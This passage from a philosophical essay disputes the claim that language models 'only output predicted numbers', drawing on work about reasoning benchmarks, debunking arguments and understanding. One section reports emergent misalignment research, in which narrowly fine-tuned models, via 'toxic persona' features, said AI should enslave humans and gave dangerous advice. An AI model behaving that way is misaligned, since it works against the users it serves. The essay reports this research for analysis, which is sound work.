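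Cappelen and Dever also consider a sceptic who adds the premise that the low-level features fully explain everything the system does. Kim's step 5 supplies this premise, so her argument doesn't contain the simple fallacy. They reply, first, that nobody knows how to establish the premise, for language models or for brains. Second, they argue that the sceptic has to specify what the low-level features explain. The sceptic must either include understanding and answering questions, which admits that the system does these things, or leave them out, which assumes what was in dispute.

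The second reply dismisses the sceptic too quickly. A sceptic can start from a fact that both sides accept, such as that the model produced the word "Paris" after a question about the capital of France, and then argue that the arithmetic explains this fact and leaves nothing for understanding to explain. This argument claims that we have no reason to suppose the model has any understanding, without assuming that it has none.

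### Superfluity and exclusion

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) analyses arguments of this kind, which use facts about a model's training or mechanism to undermine the evidence that it has a mind. The paper sorts these arguments by whether the facts are supposed to make a mental explanation unnecessary (superfluity) or rule it out (exclusion).

| Based on | Superfluity | Exclusion |
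|---|---|---|
| Training | Models learned to predict texts in which people describe their experiences, so we need not assume experiences to explain why models produce such descriptions | Understanding language requires a history of working out what speakers intend, and training on text does not provide one |
| Mechanism or function | Apparent assertions are successful next-token predictions, so we need not assume beliefs | Pain requires a body, and multiplying matrices is a disembodied process |

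Steps 4 to 6 of Kim's argument amount to a superfluity argument against agency. Such an argument has to meet two conditions.

- Competition: the two explanations must compete, so that accepting the debunking one requires rejecting the mental one.
- Better explanation: the debunking explanation must be the better of the two, for example because it assumes fewer things.

*Deflating Deflationism* argues that the first condition is harder to meet than people think. Most of us accept both that someone crossed the road because she wanted a coffee and that neurons caused her legs to move. Someone who holds that matrix multiplication rules out reasoning must either apply the same argument to people or identify a relevant difference. The description "next-token prediction" doesn't obviously rule out reasoning either, since completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is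 both next-token prediction and a logic problem.

Experiments that edit internal representations suggest that a network's higher-level states can cause its outputs even if the arithmetic is a sufficient cause of every output. When researchers changed the Othello network's representation of one square, they did so by changing numbers. The representation is a pattern in those numbers, so it doesn't compete with them as a second cause. The question of whether higher-level states have anything left to cause also arises for people, because their neurons are sufficient causes too. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought it would be "the end of the world" if his wanting something didn't literally cause him to reach for it.

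On the second condition, simplicity decides between explanations only if they are equally good in other respects. The usual argument is that explanations without mental states are simpler, but Grzankowski and colleagues object that these debunking explanations are uninformative. We can say that a model multiplied matrices whatever it writes. In one test of social understanding, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it, and the model has to say where Sally will look. If a model passes because it can keep track of what others believe, we should expect it to pass quite different tests of the same ability. Saying that it passes because it predicts tokens gives us no idea how it will do on those other tests.

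We can't infer from next-token prediction alone that a model will fail when the wording changes slightly. A deflationist may expect this failure, but that expectation comes from a different hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns. A next-token predictor could match patterns or track beliefs, and only tests can show which.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that some debunking arguments succeed. Training on human reports of experience plausibly competes with real experience as an explanation of a model's own reports. Exclusion arguments do not have to meet either condition, but they need a premise about what a mental state requires, such as a body. Cognitive scientists dispute most of these premises.

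### Genes and tokens

An earlier paper by Grzankowski, Downes and Forber compares the "just next-token prediction" slogan with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which the biologist George Williams set out in 1966 and Richard Dawkins made famous. On this view, natural selection acts only on genes, and genes build organisms as a means of being copied.

The philosopher David Hull replied by separating two roles. Replicators, such as genes, get copied. Interactors, such as organisms, deal with the world and thereby determine which replicators get copied. Grzankowski and colleagues think that tokens resemble genes in this respect. A model assembles an answer one token at a time, but the whole answer succeeds or fails with the user. They also point to a formal similarity. In a simple kind of reinforcement learning, a successful response gains weight and becomes more frequent, just as a successful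 type becomes more common in a population.

They illustrate what the low-level view leaves out with two imaginary models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so next-token prediction alone doesn't explain why the baseball model can identify who pitched well in the 1970s but can't describe how to whisk an egg.

A defender of the slogan could reply that the models had different training texts. This is a good explanation, but it works because one set was about baseball and the other about baking. Kim's note similarly attributes limited predictability partly to "hidden patterns within data", which are facts about the world and how it is described, not about a network's parts.

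The analogy with genes has a weakness. Grzankowski and colleagues cite selfish genetic elements, stretches of DNA that spread by making extra copies of themselves even when this harms the organism, as evidence that selection works on more than one level. But biologists who favour the gene's-eye view count these elements as one of its successes, because they are what one would expect if genes compete to be copied. The gene-level description earned respect by predicting something that people who thought only about organisms would have missed, and the numeric description of networks would need a similar success.

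### A model that learned more than insecure code

A discovery from early 2025 is a good test of what each description can predict. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned language models, which means they trained finished models further on a small set of examples. These examples taught the models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then became misaligned on questions unrelated to programming, meaning that they acted against the intentions or interests of the people they were supposed to serve.

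Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, give the details and add new experiments. The training data contained 6,000 requests for help with code, each followed, without comment, by code with a security flaw. After fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions about other topics, up from 0% before fine-tuning. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans and gave a bored user dangerous advice about old medicines. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. The rate depends heavily on the choice of questions, and for GPT-4o it was 6% on a broader set of 48.

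Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the misalignment depends on the intention the examples seem to reveal, as well as on their content.

In another experiment, researchers told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They then removed the instruction and used the lists as training data. The lists often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on them, mainly when the test questions had a similar format. It showed almost no misalignment after training on lists that a model had written without the instruction or with an instruction to be helpful. Kim's description fits the harmful lists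 very well, because even the training data are numbers, but it fits the harmless lists equally well.

### The persona explanation

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They broke down the model's activity into 2.1 million features and compared each feature's strength before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They then took the 1,000 features that had risen most and strengthened each one in the original model to see whether it caused misbehaviour.

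The most influential feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responds mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. Strengthening the toxic-persona feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many kinds of characters in pretraining because its texts contain them. When fine-tuning rewards bad advice, it can reduce the loss by strengthening a malicious or sarcastic character, which makes that advice more probable. The same character also influences answers to other questions. Error minimisation explains this result only in combination with how the model had organised what it learned from stories and jokes.

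The features also gave an earlier warning than ordinary tests. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the toxic-persona feature was already more active, but the models gave no misaligned answers. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers an alternative explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. Erosion can't fully explain the effect, because OpenAI's group found it in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and Betley's group found it in a base model that had no post-training.

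*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) supports the persona explanation in some respects. The researchers found similar features in four open models and raised misalignment to as much as 62% by strengthening single features. They then searched a million web documents for the likely source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

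Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the persona in an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning it on bad advice. He gave the model identical texts, once with an instruction that presented the speaker as reckless and once as careful, and recorded how its activity differed. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the pattern to the model without fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

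The model also failed to learn the bad advice itself, which weakens the blocking result. Nadaf's own fine-tuned models did not reproduce the contrast that suggested intention plays a role. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the same code with an educational purpose did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. A difference in the expected direction appeared only in how the first training step changed the model's probabilities.

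### Predicting where the misbehaviour spreads

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject talk of evil personas and offer a numerical account that a deflationist should prefer. Before the harmful fine-tuning, they measured how similar a model's activity on the future training data was to its activity on each of 822 test prompts. The closer a prompt was to the training data by this measure, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. For models without the harmful fine-tuning, it was −0.07.

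These figures make the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is. The researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out much of the variation, and reported the layer that gave the best result. For three of the four datasets, the nearby prompts were also the more open-ended ones, which leave more room for a harmful answer. Still, the pattern held across many layers and for the insecure-code data, where open-endedness can't explain it.

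This result only partly supports the numeric description. The distance is a number that can be calculated without psychology, but it is also a coarse-graining, because it summarises thousands of activity values in one quantity that predicts what the model will do. It works because the model represents similar requests in similar ways. Kim's claim that the network outputs predicted numbers implies nothing about the distance. The distance also predicts only where harm will spread once training has caused some, and doesn't explain why training on insecure code leads to talk of enslaving humans.

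| Description | What it would lead us to expect | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| The network outputs predicted numbers | Nothing in particular | True of every model, whether it misbehaves or not |
| Fine-tuning lowers the loss on insecure code | More insecure code | True, but misbehaviour also spread to unrelated questions |
| Fine-tuning erodes safety training | No effect on models without such training | These models also became misaligned |
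| Fine-tuning strengthens a persona | Broad misbehaviour that depends on the persona's features | Confirmed in several models, though the misbehaviour is less uniform than one would expect |
| Harm spreads to prompts that the model represents as similar | More harm on prompts closer to the training data | Confirmed in 12 settings, but not when small changes leave a prompt's meaning the same |

None of these descriptions predicted the original discovery, which surprised even researchers in the field, according to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. The persona explanation came afterwards, so it can be criticised for the same failure to predict as "it's only matrix multiplication". But researchers could then use it to design new experiments, some of which could have proved it wrong. This also matters for Kim's legal purpose, because a court deciding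 whether a company should have foreseen that its fine-tuned model would give dangerous advice needs to know what a higher-level description would have led the company to expect.

Some of the evidence is also fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the misalignment but found that it was very sensitive to superficial features of the data. Training on a few dozen examples of good financial advice seemed to remove the misalignment at once, as similarly small amounts of good data had in OpenAI's experiments. Most of this effect disappeared when they made the good answers as short as the bad ones.

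### Whether the argument also applies to brains

If Kim's reasoning were sound for networks, it would seem to apply to people too. Everything a person does in public, from telling a joke to signing a contract, consists of muscle contractions that follow signals from the senses. Cells and their interactions determine these contractions. In terms of brute fact, then, human capability reduces to contracting muscles. Few people would accept that this fully explains why a judge decided a case one way rather than the other.

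Some neuroscientists also think that brains minimise prediction error, which would make the parallel closer. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts the signals from its senses and corrects itself when they differ. In a simple model, the brain has an estimate m of something in the world, such as the distance of a ball, and predicts the signal g(m) that the ball should cause. If the actual signal is s, then

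prediction error = s − g(m)

The model quickly adjusts m to reduce the squared error, which corresponds to perceiving where the ball is. It slowly adjusts the connections that determine g, which corresponds to learning. Larger models stack several of these stages. Each stage predicts the activity of the one below and receives the errors in return.

The blogger Scott Alexander relies on this theory in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). He argues that the slogan confuses levels of optimisation. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, much as companies design models for profit. Most of their abilities then come from a learning process, which in his view predicts the next sensation in brains and the next token in models. This process builds knowledge and procedures, such as what tigers do or how to carry the one when adding. These rest on strange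 low-level codes, such as the curve that Claude uses to count characters and the doughnut-shaped patterns of activity that brain cells use to track a person's location.

Alexander argues that a person solving an equation isn't thinking about reproduction or trying to predict sensations, even though evolution selected the brain for reproduction. A monk may use that same brain to take a vow of celibacy. Similarly, a model that learned arithmetic by predicting tokens may simply be doing arithmetic.

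The comparison has limits. An animal can move its body to change what it senses, but a model in pretraining has no influence on the text it receives. An animal also has to maintain itself and may die if it misjudges its need for water or warmth, whereas a language model doesn't have to do anything to keep existing. Some theorists hold that minds depend on having something at stake, as an animal does.

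The evidence for predictive coding is also in dispute. Supporters point out that neurons often respond less to an expected sight or sound than to a surprising one. But neurons also respond less to anything they have just responded to, and the two effects are hard to separate. Critics add that the theory has so many versions that almost any result fits one of them. Alexander presents the theory with more confidence than this evidence supports.

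His main point holds without it, because that point depends only on the uncontroversial premise that evolution selected brains for reproduction. The differences between animals and models don't save Kim's argument either. The claim that a mind needs a body or a life to maintain is an exclusion argument, and it might be correct. But it would apply equally to a disembodied machine that produced words or voltages, so it doesn't depend on the premise that the output consists of numbers.

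A deflationist could accept the parallel and conclude that talk of human beliefs and intentions is also mistaken. A few philosophers have defended this view. Kim can hardly adopt it, since she wants lawyers to look for the people who caused a harm, and courts judge people partly by what they knew and intended.

### Whether higher-level talk is a useful fiction

A better answer for the deflationist is that higher-level descriptions are useful but not true. Sailors navigate by a sun that "rises", and a planner may design flats for an average household of 2.3 people. Likewise, a researcher may find it convenient to say that a model has adopted an evil persona, even if no such persona exists.

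The deflationist can add that this fiction misleads people when they fill it in with what they know about humans. Research on emergent misalignment provides examples. A malicious person would presumably help with openly harmful requests, but models trained on insecure code usually still refuse them. A malicious person's answers also wouldn't depend much on stray characters at the end of a question, but when Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to their test questions, the average harm score for the same question varied by 51 to 74 points on a 100-point scale.

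They also compared the fine-tuned models with models told to be evil. Harm fell with distance from the training data in all four fine-tuned models, but showed no consistent trend across the instructed models. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't produce a general evil persona. However, in one of the four models the instruction produced the same trend as the fine-tuning, which complicates that conclusion.

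Defenders of the persona explanation acknowledge that it is incomplete. One version, the persona selection model, holds that post-training brings out one of the characters a language model learned in pretraining. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that this theory does not predict how coherent the character will be, or whether the character can fully explain what the model does.

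These failures are good reasons to be careful with the word "persona", but they don't show that the underlying pattern is a fiction. Researchers can make a model's answers better or worse by weakening or strengthening the features they found, whereas nobody can change a town's birth rate by operating on the average household. Li and colleagues also found that such patterns don't always carry over from one model to another. They took a pattern found in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, and the medical model's misaligned answers rose from about 4% to 15%. Removing the medical model's own pattern reduced them to about 1%.

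Researchers had to compare a human concept with a better predictor to find out that the concept mispredicts. Here the better predictor was the distance between a prompt and the training data, measured in the model's own activity. This distance is less psychological than a persona, but it still describes what the network's numbers represent. A deflationist who wants to replace talk of personas therefore needs a better description at a similar level, and the fact that the network outputs numbers doesn't provide one.

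## Reasoning, calculation and proof as abilities

The claim that a network can add describes it at a higher level than its parameters, and it can be tested. It implies that the network will reliably get sums right over some range, including sums it has never seen. The range can be limited, so a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display can add even though it can't show a nine-digit total. But a network that has only memorised 30% of an addition table can't add, because it has no reliable way to answer the other sums.

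The range of cases is harder to specify for reasoning or proving theorems, because nobody can list them all. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal. They require novelty because a system could otherwise repeat a solution it had seen.

Psychologists and linguists also distinguish competence from performance. Competence is the underlying ability, such as knowing the rules of a grammar, and performance is what someone does on a particular occasion. A student who freezes in an exam may have the competence without the performance. Performance can also occur without competence, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). A student who has memorised the solution to a textbook problem may be lost when the numbers change.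 Mitchell also describes an AI system that answered questions about diagrams in scientific papers. It could still answer them when the researchers left out the diagrams, because the wording of the questions revealed the answers.

### What a failure is evidence of

Sceptics often point to a simple question that a model gets wrong and conclude that its successes elsewhere did not reflect the abilities they seemed to show. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the robustness strategy in *Deflating Deflationism*.

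1. If a model has some capability, it should perform robustly on any type of task for which that capability is enough.
2. The model fails at a task of this type.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the capability, because the capability no longer best explains its successes.

This is a reasonable argument, and a tutor would make it about a student who did well only on the tutor's own tests. But how far a failure should lower our confidence depends on how often a model with the capability would fail the same task, compared with a model without it. Suppose we think a model is equally likely to have or lack the capability. If models with the capability fail a certain question 30% of the time and models without it fail 90% of the time, one failure lowers the probability that the model has the capability from 50% to 25%. If both kinds of model fail equally often, the probability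 stays at 50%.

Language models notoriously struggled to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem of perception, since a model may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as individual letters. This is a good reason not to infer much about reasoning from the mistake. But tokenization only partly explains it, because a model can learn from text how its tokens are spelled, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku learned how many characters they have.

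The altered surgeon riddle is more awkward for defenders of the models. In the original, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon due to operate on his son says "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models kept giving this answer when people changed the riddle so that the mother had died, or emphasised that the surgeon was a man. The altered versions gave the models all the information they needed, and their answer contradicted it.

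Grzankowski and colleagues reply that people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, and nobody concludes from it that people can't reason about the Bible. In both cases, a familiar question seems to trigger a learned answer too quickly.

The parallel shows only that a model which makes such a mistake may still be able to reason. We excuse people because we have plenty of other evidence that they know who built the Ark, and we need similar evidence about the model. That evidence has to come from new questions, but it is unclear how new they must be. Changing the names in a familiar puzzle may not rule out memorisation, but people also do better on problems in a familiar form.

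### School mathematics with the numbers changed

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested robustness using GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics questions that may have been in the models' training data. They turned 100 of the questions into templates, generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers, and tested 25 models on these 5,000 questions. In another version of the test, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

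In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original questions (%) | New names and numbers (%) | Irrelevant clause added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
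| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models of the time imitated reasoning steps from their training data and could not do genuine logical reasoning.

The middle column is weak evidence for this. A score of 96% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a difference of 3.3 points could easily be due to chance. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected to the statistical test behind the comparison, and Mirzadeh and colleagues now concede that the differences are not significant under their critics' assumptions. Longer questions did separate the models. With two extra relevant clauses, Gemma2-9b-it's score fell to 41.8%, while o1-preview still scored 94.0%.

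The drops in the last column are far too large to be due to chance. Most models did no better even after seeing eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause. Some of the mistakes are understandable, since pupils also learn that every number in a school problem is usually there for a reason, but others are not. For example, when asked what Liam should pay now for some school supplies, given that prices were 10% lower last year, o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291. Still, it got more than three-quarters of these questions right. That score counts against saying that it couldn't do school mathematics at all, and also against saying that it did so robustly.

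### A puzzle that gets longer

The following year, several of the same researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which attracted much more attention. They tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer, including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. They took 25 samples from each model at each size.

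The best known of these puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. The player has to move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023. On every puzzle, the models' accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm hardly helped, even though they then only had to carry it out.

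Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment largely written by the model Claude Opus. His most damaging point was that some of the River Crossing puzzles were unsolvable. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. When the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet models were marked wrong for not solving it. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short, sometimes with a note that the answer was shortened. When he asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models did very well, though he ran only a few trials.

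Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the impossible crossings and the largest towers, but defended their conclusion. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves, long before the models ran out of space. Claude also failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues objected to using programs as evidence because standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data. The objection is fair, since a model could write such a program from memory, but this makes the program weak evidence either way. The study's main finding still concerns carrying out a procedure, which is only one part of reasoning.

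Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so answer length could no longer be the obstacle, but the model still began to fail at around 8 disks. On River Crossing, larger puzzles were not always harder. The model reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

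### How small errors produce a collapse

A sudden fall in accuracy can come from small errors rather than the loss of an ability, as with the ten-token answers that count only if every token is right. A solver that gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, solves the 5-disk puzzle in 73% of attempts, the 8-disk puzzle in 8%, and the 10-disk puzzle almost never. But such errors can't be the whole explanation. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10. Removing the randomness from R1's choice of tokens also didn't stop its accuracy from collapsing.

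Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that a model's attention is slightly imprecise and that these imprecisions add up over a long text until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. If q is 2, it simplifies to

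accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. The table uses r = 0.0005 and compares the result with independent errors that give the same accuracy at length 20.

| Length of task | Accuracy if errors accumulate | Accuracy if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 99% |
| 40 | 71% | 99% |
| 80 | 27% | 97% |
| 160 | 8% | 95% |

The solver is the same in every row and only the task length changes, yet accumulating errors produce a steep drop. Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on three models and eight tasks, including arithmetic and the Tower of Hanoi, with about 200,000 prompts. It usually fitted well, though it failed completely in one case. A good fit doesn't prove that attention is the cause, and a version of the formula with a different exponent fitted about as well. But researchers can now explain the curves without assuming that reasoning breaks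 down at some size.

If the trouble is an accumulation of slips, then checking each step should remove it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. They gave each call to a language model a single move to make and only the information needed for it. They repeated the call until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes, and discarded suspicious responses, such as those in the wrong format. If a single call is right with probability p and all the errors agree on one wrong answer, which is the worst case, then

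chance that the vote is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99, a three-vote lead would complete the whole puzzle without a mistake about 34% of the time, and a four-vote lead would do so about 99% of the time. The system made every move correctly, and relatively small models were enough.

People had divided the task into steps in advance, so this is no evidence that the models could have planned it. It does show that a network that is unreliable at a long task can still be the main component of a system that does it reliably. Whether "the AI" can solve the puzzle therefore depends on whether the term refers to the network or the whole system.

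### The results of 2026

The models in all these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models do far better on tests designed to be unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation launched one such test, *ARC-AGI-3*, in March 2026. It puts players in game-like environments without instructions, so they have to work out the rules. People could solve all the environments, while the best models scored under 1%.

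In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, still far above the scores from March. If the adaptation only removed an obstacle, as glasses do for someone taking a written exam, then 100% is the better measure of the model's competence. If it supplied part of the solution, some of the credit belongs to the people who built the adapted setup.

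Mathematics provides a stricter test of novelty, because nobody can have memorised the proof of an open problem. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, they are

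determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

The determinant and the permanent are both sums of products, and the number of products grows rapidly with the size of the table, reaching about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20 rows. A well-known shortcut avoids most of this work for the determinant. The new proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Both proofs come with versions that a computer can check line by line.

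A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, appeared the same month. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, determines how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution.

These proofs meet the definition of reasoning that Mirzadeh and colleagues used to argue that earlier models fell short, because the goal was novel and the steps are logically valid. Mathematicians also combine techniques from published work, so doing this would not disqualify the systems. Their reliability is more relevant, since one success in a very large number of attempts would be a poor basis for saying that a system can prove theorems of this difficulty. But a proof checker rejects invalid attempts, so a mathematician can depend on a system that usually fails, as long as it succeeds within a practical number of attempts.

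### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues could accept all of this and still deny that such systems are intelligent. They distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which they define as the ability to do more with less, and which calculators lack. Their example of doing more with less is the inverse square law, a single idea that physicists extended by analogy from gravity to electricity and sound. They expected language models to exceed people at many tasks, as calculators have for decades, but considered the models' intelligence unproven.

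Krakauer and colleagues (2025) also point to how people learn from instruction. In one experiment, monkeys and people learned by trial and error which symbols go together in which context, and their brains came to represent the contexts in a similar way. A person who was told the rule could reach this state within minutes. They wrote that nobody had demonstrated the same in a language model. Chatbots follow new instructions without retraining, but to satisfy Krakauer and colleagues, a researcher would have to show that the instruction gives the network a new and simpler internal organisation.

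Mitchell, one of the three authors, discussed a mathematical result in the interview with Quanta Magazine, recorded in July 2026. An AI model had recently solved the unit distance problem, one of many that Paul Erdős left, by combining two areas of mathematics in a way that people had hardly tried. Mitchell considers this creative, but it reminded her of a much older discovery program that combined ideas by the hundred and left a person to pick out the few good ones. She wanted to know how much text the new model had generated and how many wrong paths it had taken. She also finds it hard to say what transfer to a new domain would mean for a model trained on nearly all of mathematics.

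The November proofs came after that interview, and they weaken some of these doubts more than others. The comparison with the older program is less apt now that a machine can tell a valid proof from an invalid one, although a person may still have to judge which theorems are interesting. It is also harder to describe these systems as collections of narrow routines, since no existing routine could have produced the results. But the proofs do not show whether the systems did more with less. A short and elegant proof can come out of an enormous search, and Krakauer and colleagues expected brute force to be useful for some problems. To answer their question, researchers would have to measure how much computation and data the systems needed, and look inside them for the compact ideas.

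Mitchell also warns against generalising from mathematics, citing the old saying in AI that hard things are easy and easy things are hard. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but this didn't lead to comparable success in other fields. She mentions that language models can write a coherent short story and then fail in strange ways when asked about it. The success on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that progress is not confined to mathematics, but a set of games is also very different from most of what people do.

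### What the numeric description leaves open

Each of these disputes depended on specific evidence, such as an irrelevant clause about kiwis, the number of pairs in a boat, or a proof that a computer could check. The fact that a network outputs predicted numbers played no part in any of them, because it is equally true of the model that answers that a male surgeon is the boy's mother and of the model that proves VP ≠ VNP.

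Kim could reply that she never meant her argument to rank models, and that proving a theorem is one more thing numeric prediction can do. This is consistent, but it gives up the suggestion that describing an ability this way diminishes it. If numeric prediction can settle a question that mathematicians had worked on for more than four decades, then we can't conclude from "it boils down to numeric prediction" that the system can't reason, calculate or prove. Nor can a hospital or a bank use that claim to predict whether a model will ignore an irrelevant detail in a patient's notes or a loan application. They could find out only by testing the model on such cases.

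## Understanding, belief, agency and consciousness

In step 6 of her argument, Kim says that attributing human-like agency or personality to a network is as odd as personifying crystal growth. She counts agency and "subjectively experienced qualities such as mental states" among the top-down powers that her account rejects. But philosophers set different conditions for understanding, belief, agency and consciousness, so a network might meet those for one but not another.

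### The octopus

The best-known argument that language models don't understand language comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020). The paper defines meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a person can intend to communicate with it. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. When someone says "Open the window!", the intention concerns a window, which is outside language.

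In Bender and Koller's story, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that to similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it never learned which things the words stand for. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller sent it a similar plea.

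Today's chatbots give sensible answers to such questions. Bender and Koller expected a learner of form alone to fail eventually, because people keep saying new things and the learner would have to memorise infinitely many replies. That underestimates how far networks can generalise. But their claim about meaning doesn't depend on the learner failing, because they think A supplies the meaning of the octopus's replies and would do so even if the replies were good. If a model trained only on text could translate accurately, they would conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This makes their claim very hard to test by behaviour.

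Bender and Koller's argument concerns what a learner receives, not what it outputs. Their octopus would understand no more if it spoke in a human voice instead of sending telegraph signals. They accept that a system could learn some meaning if its training included more than form. They imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub but never shown a program running, and they think it unfair to expect such a model to run one. They concede that a model could learn something from the tests in some of that code, which pair inputs with correct outputs, if its developers equipped it to use them. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks does roughly this when it rewards programs that pass their tests. Many current models also learn from images paired with text. By Bender and Koller's standard, such networks could learn some meaning even though they output only numbers.

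### Whether words need intentions

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts, and not mainly in contact with objects. This view is known as conceptual role theory. They point out that a postage stamp could be made of glass or be too small to see, and that intelligent ants might use a scent. Something is a stamp because of its connection with payment, letters and delivery. They argue that text contains a great deal of evidence about such relations, and cite a study in which a model trained only on text recovered much of the layout of colour space, meaning which colours are close to which.

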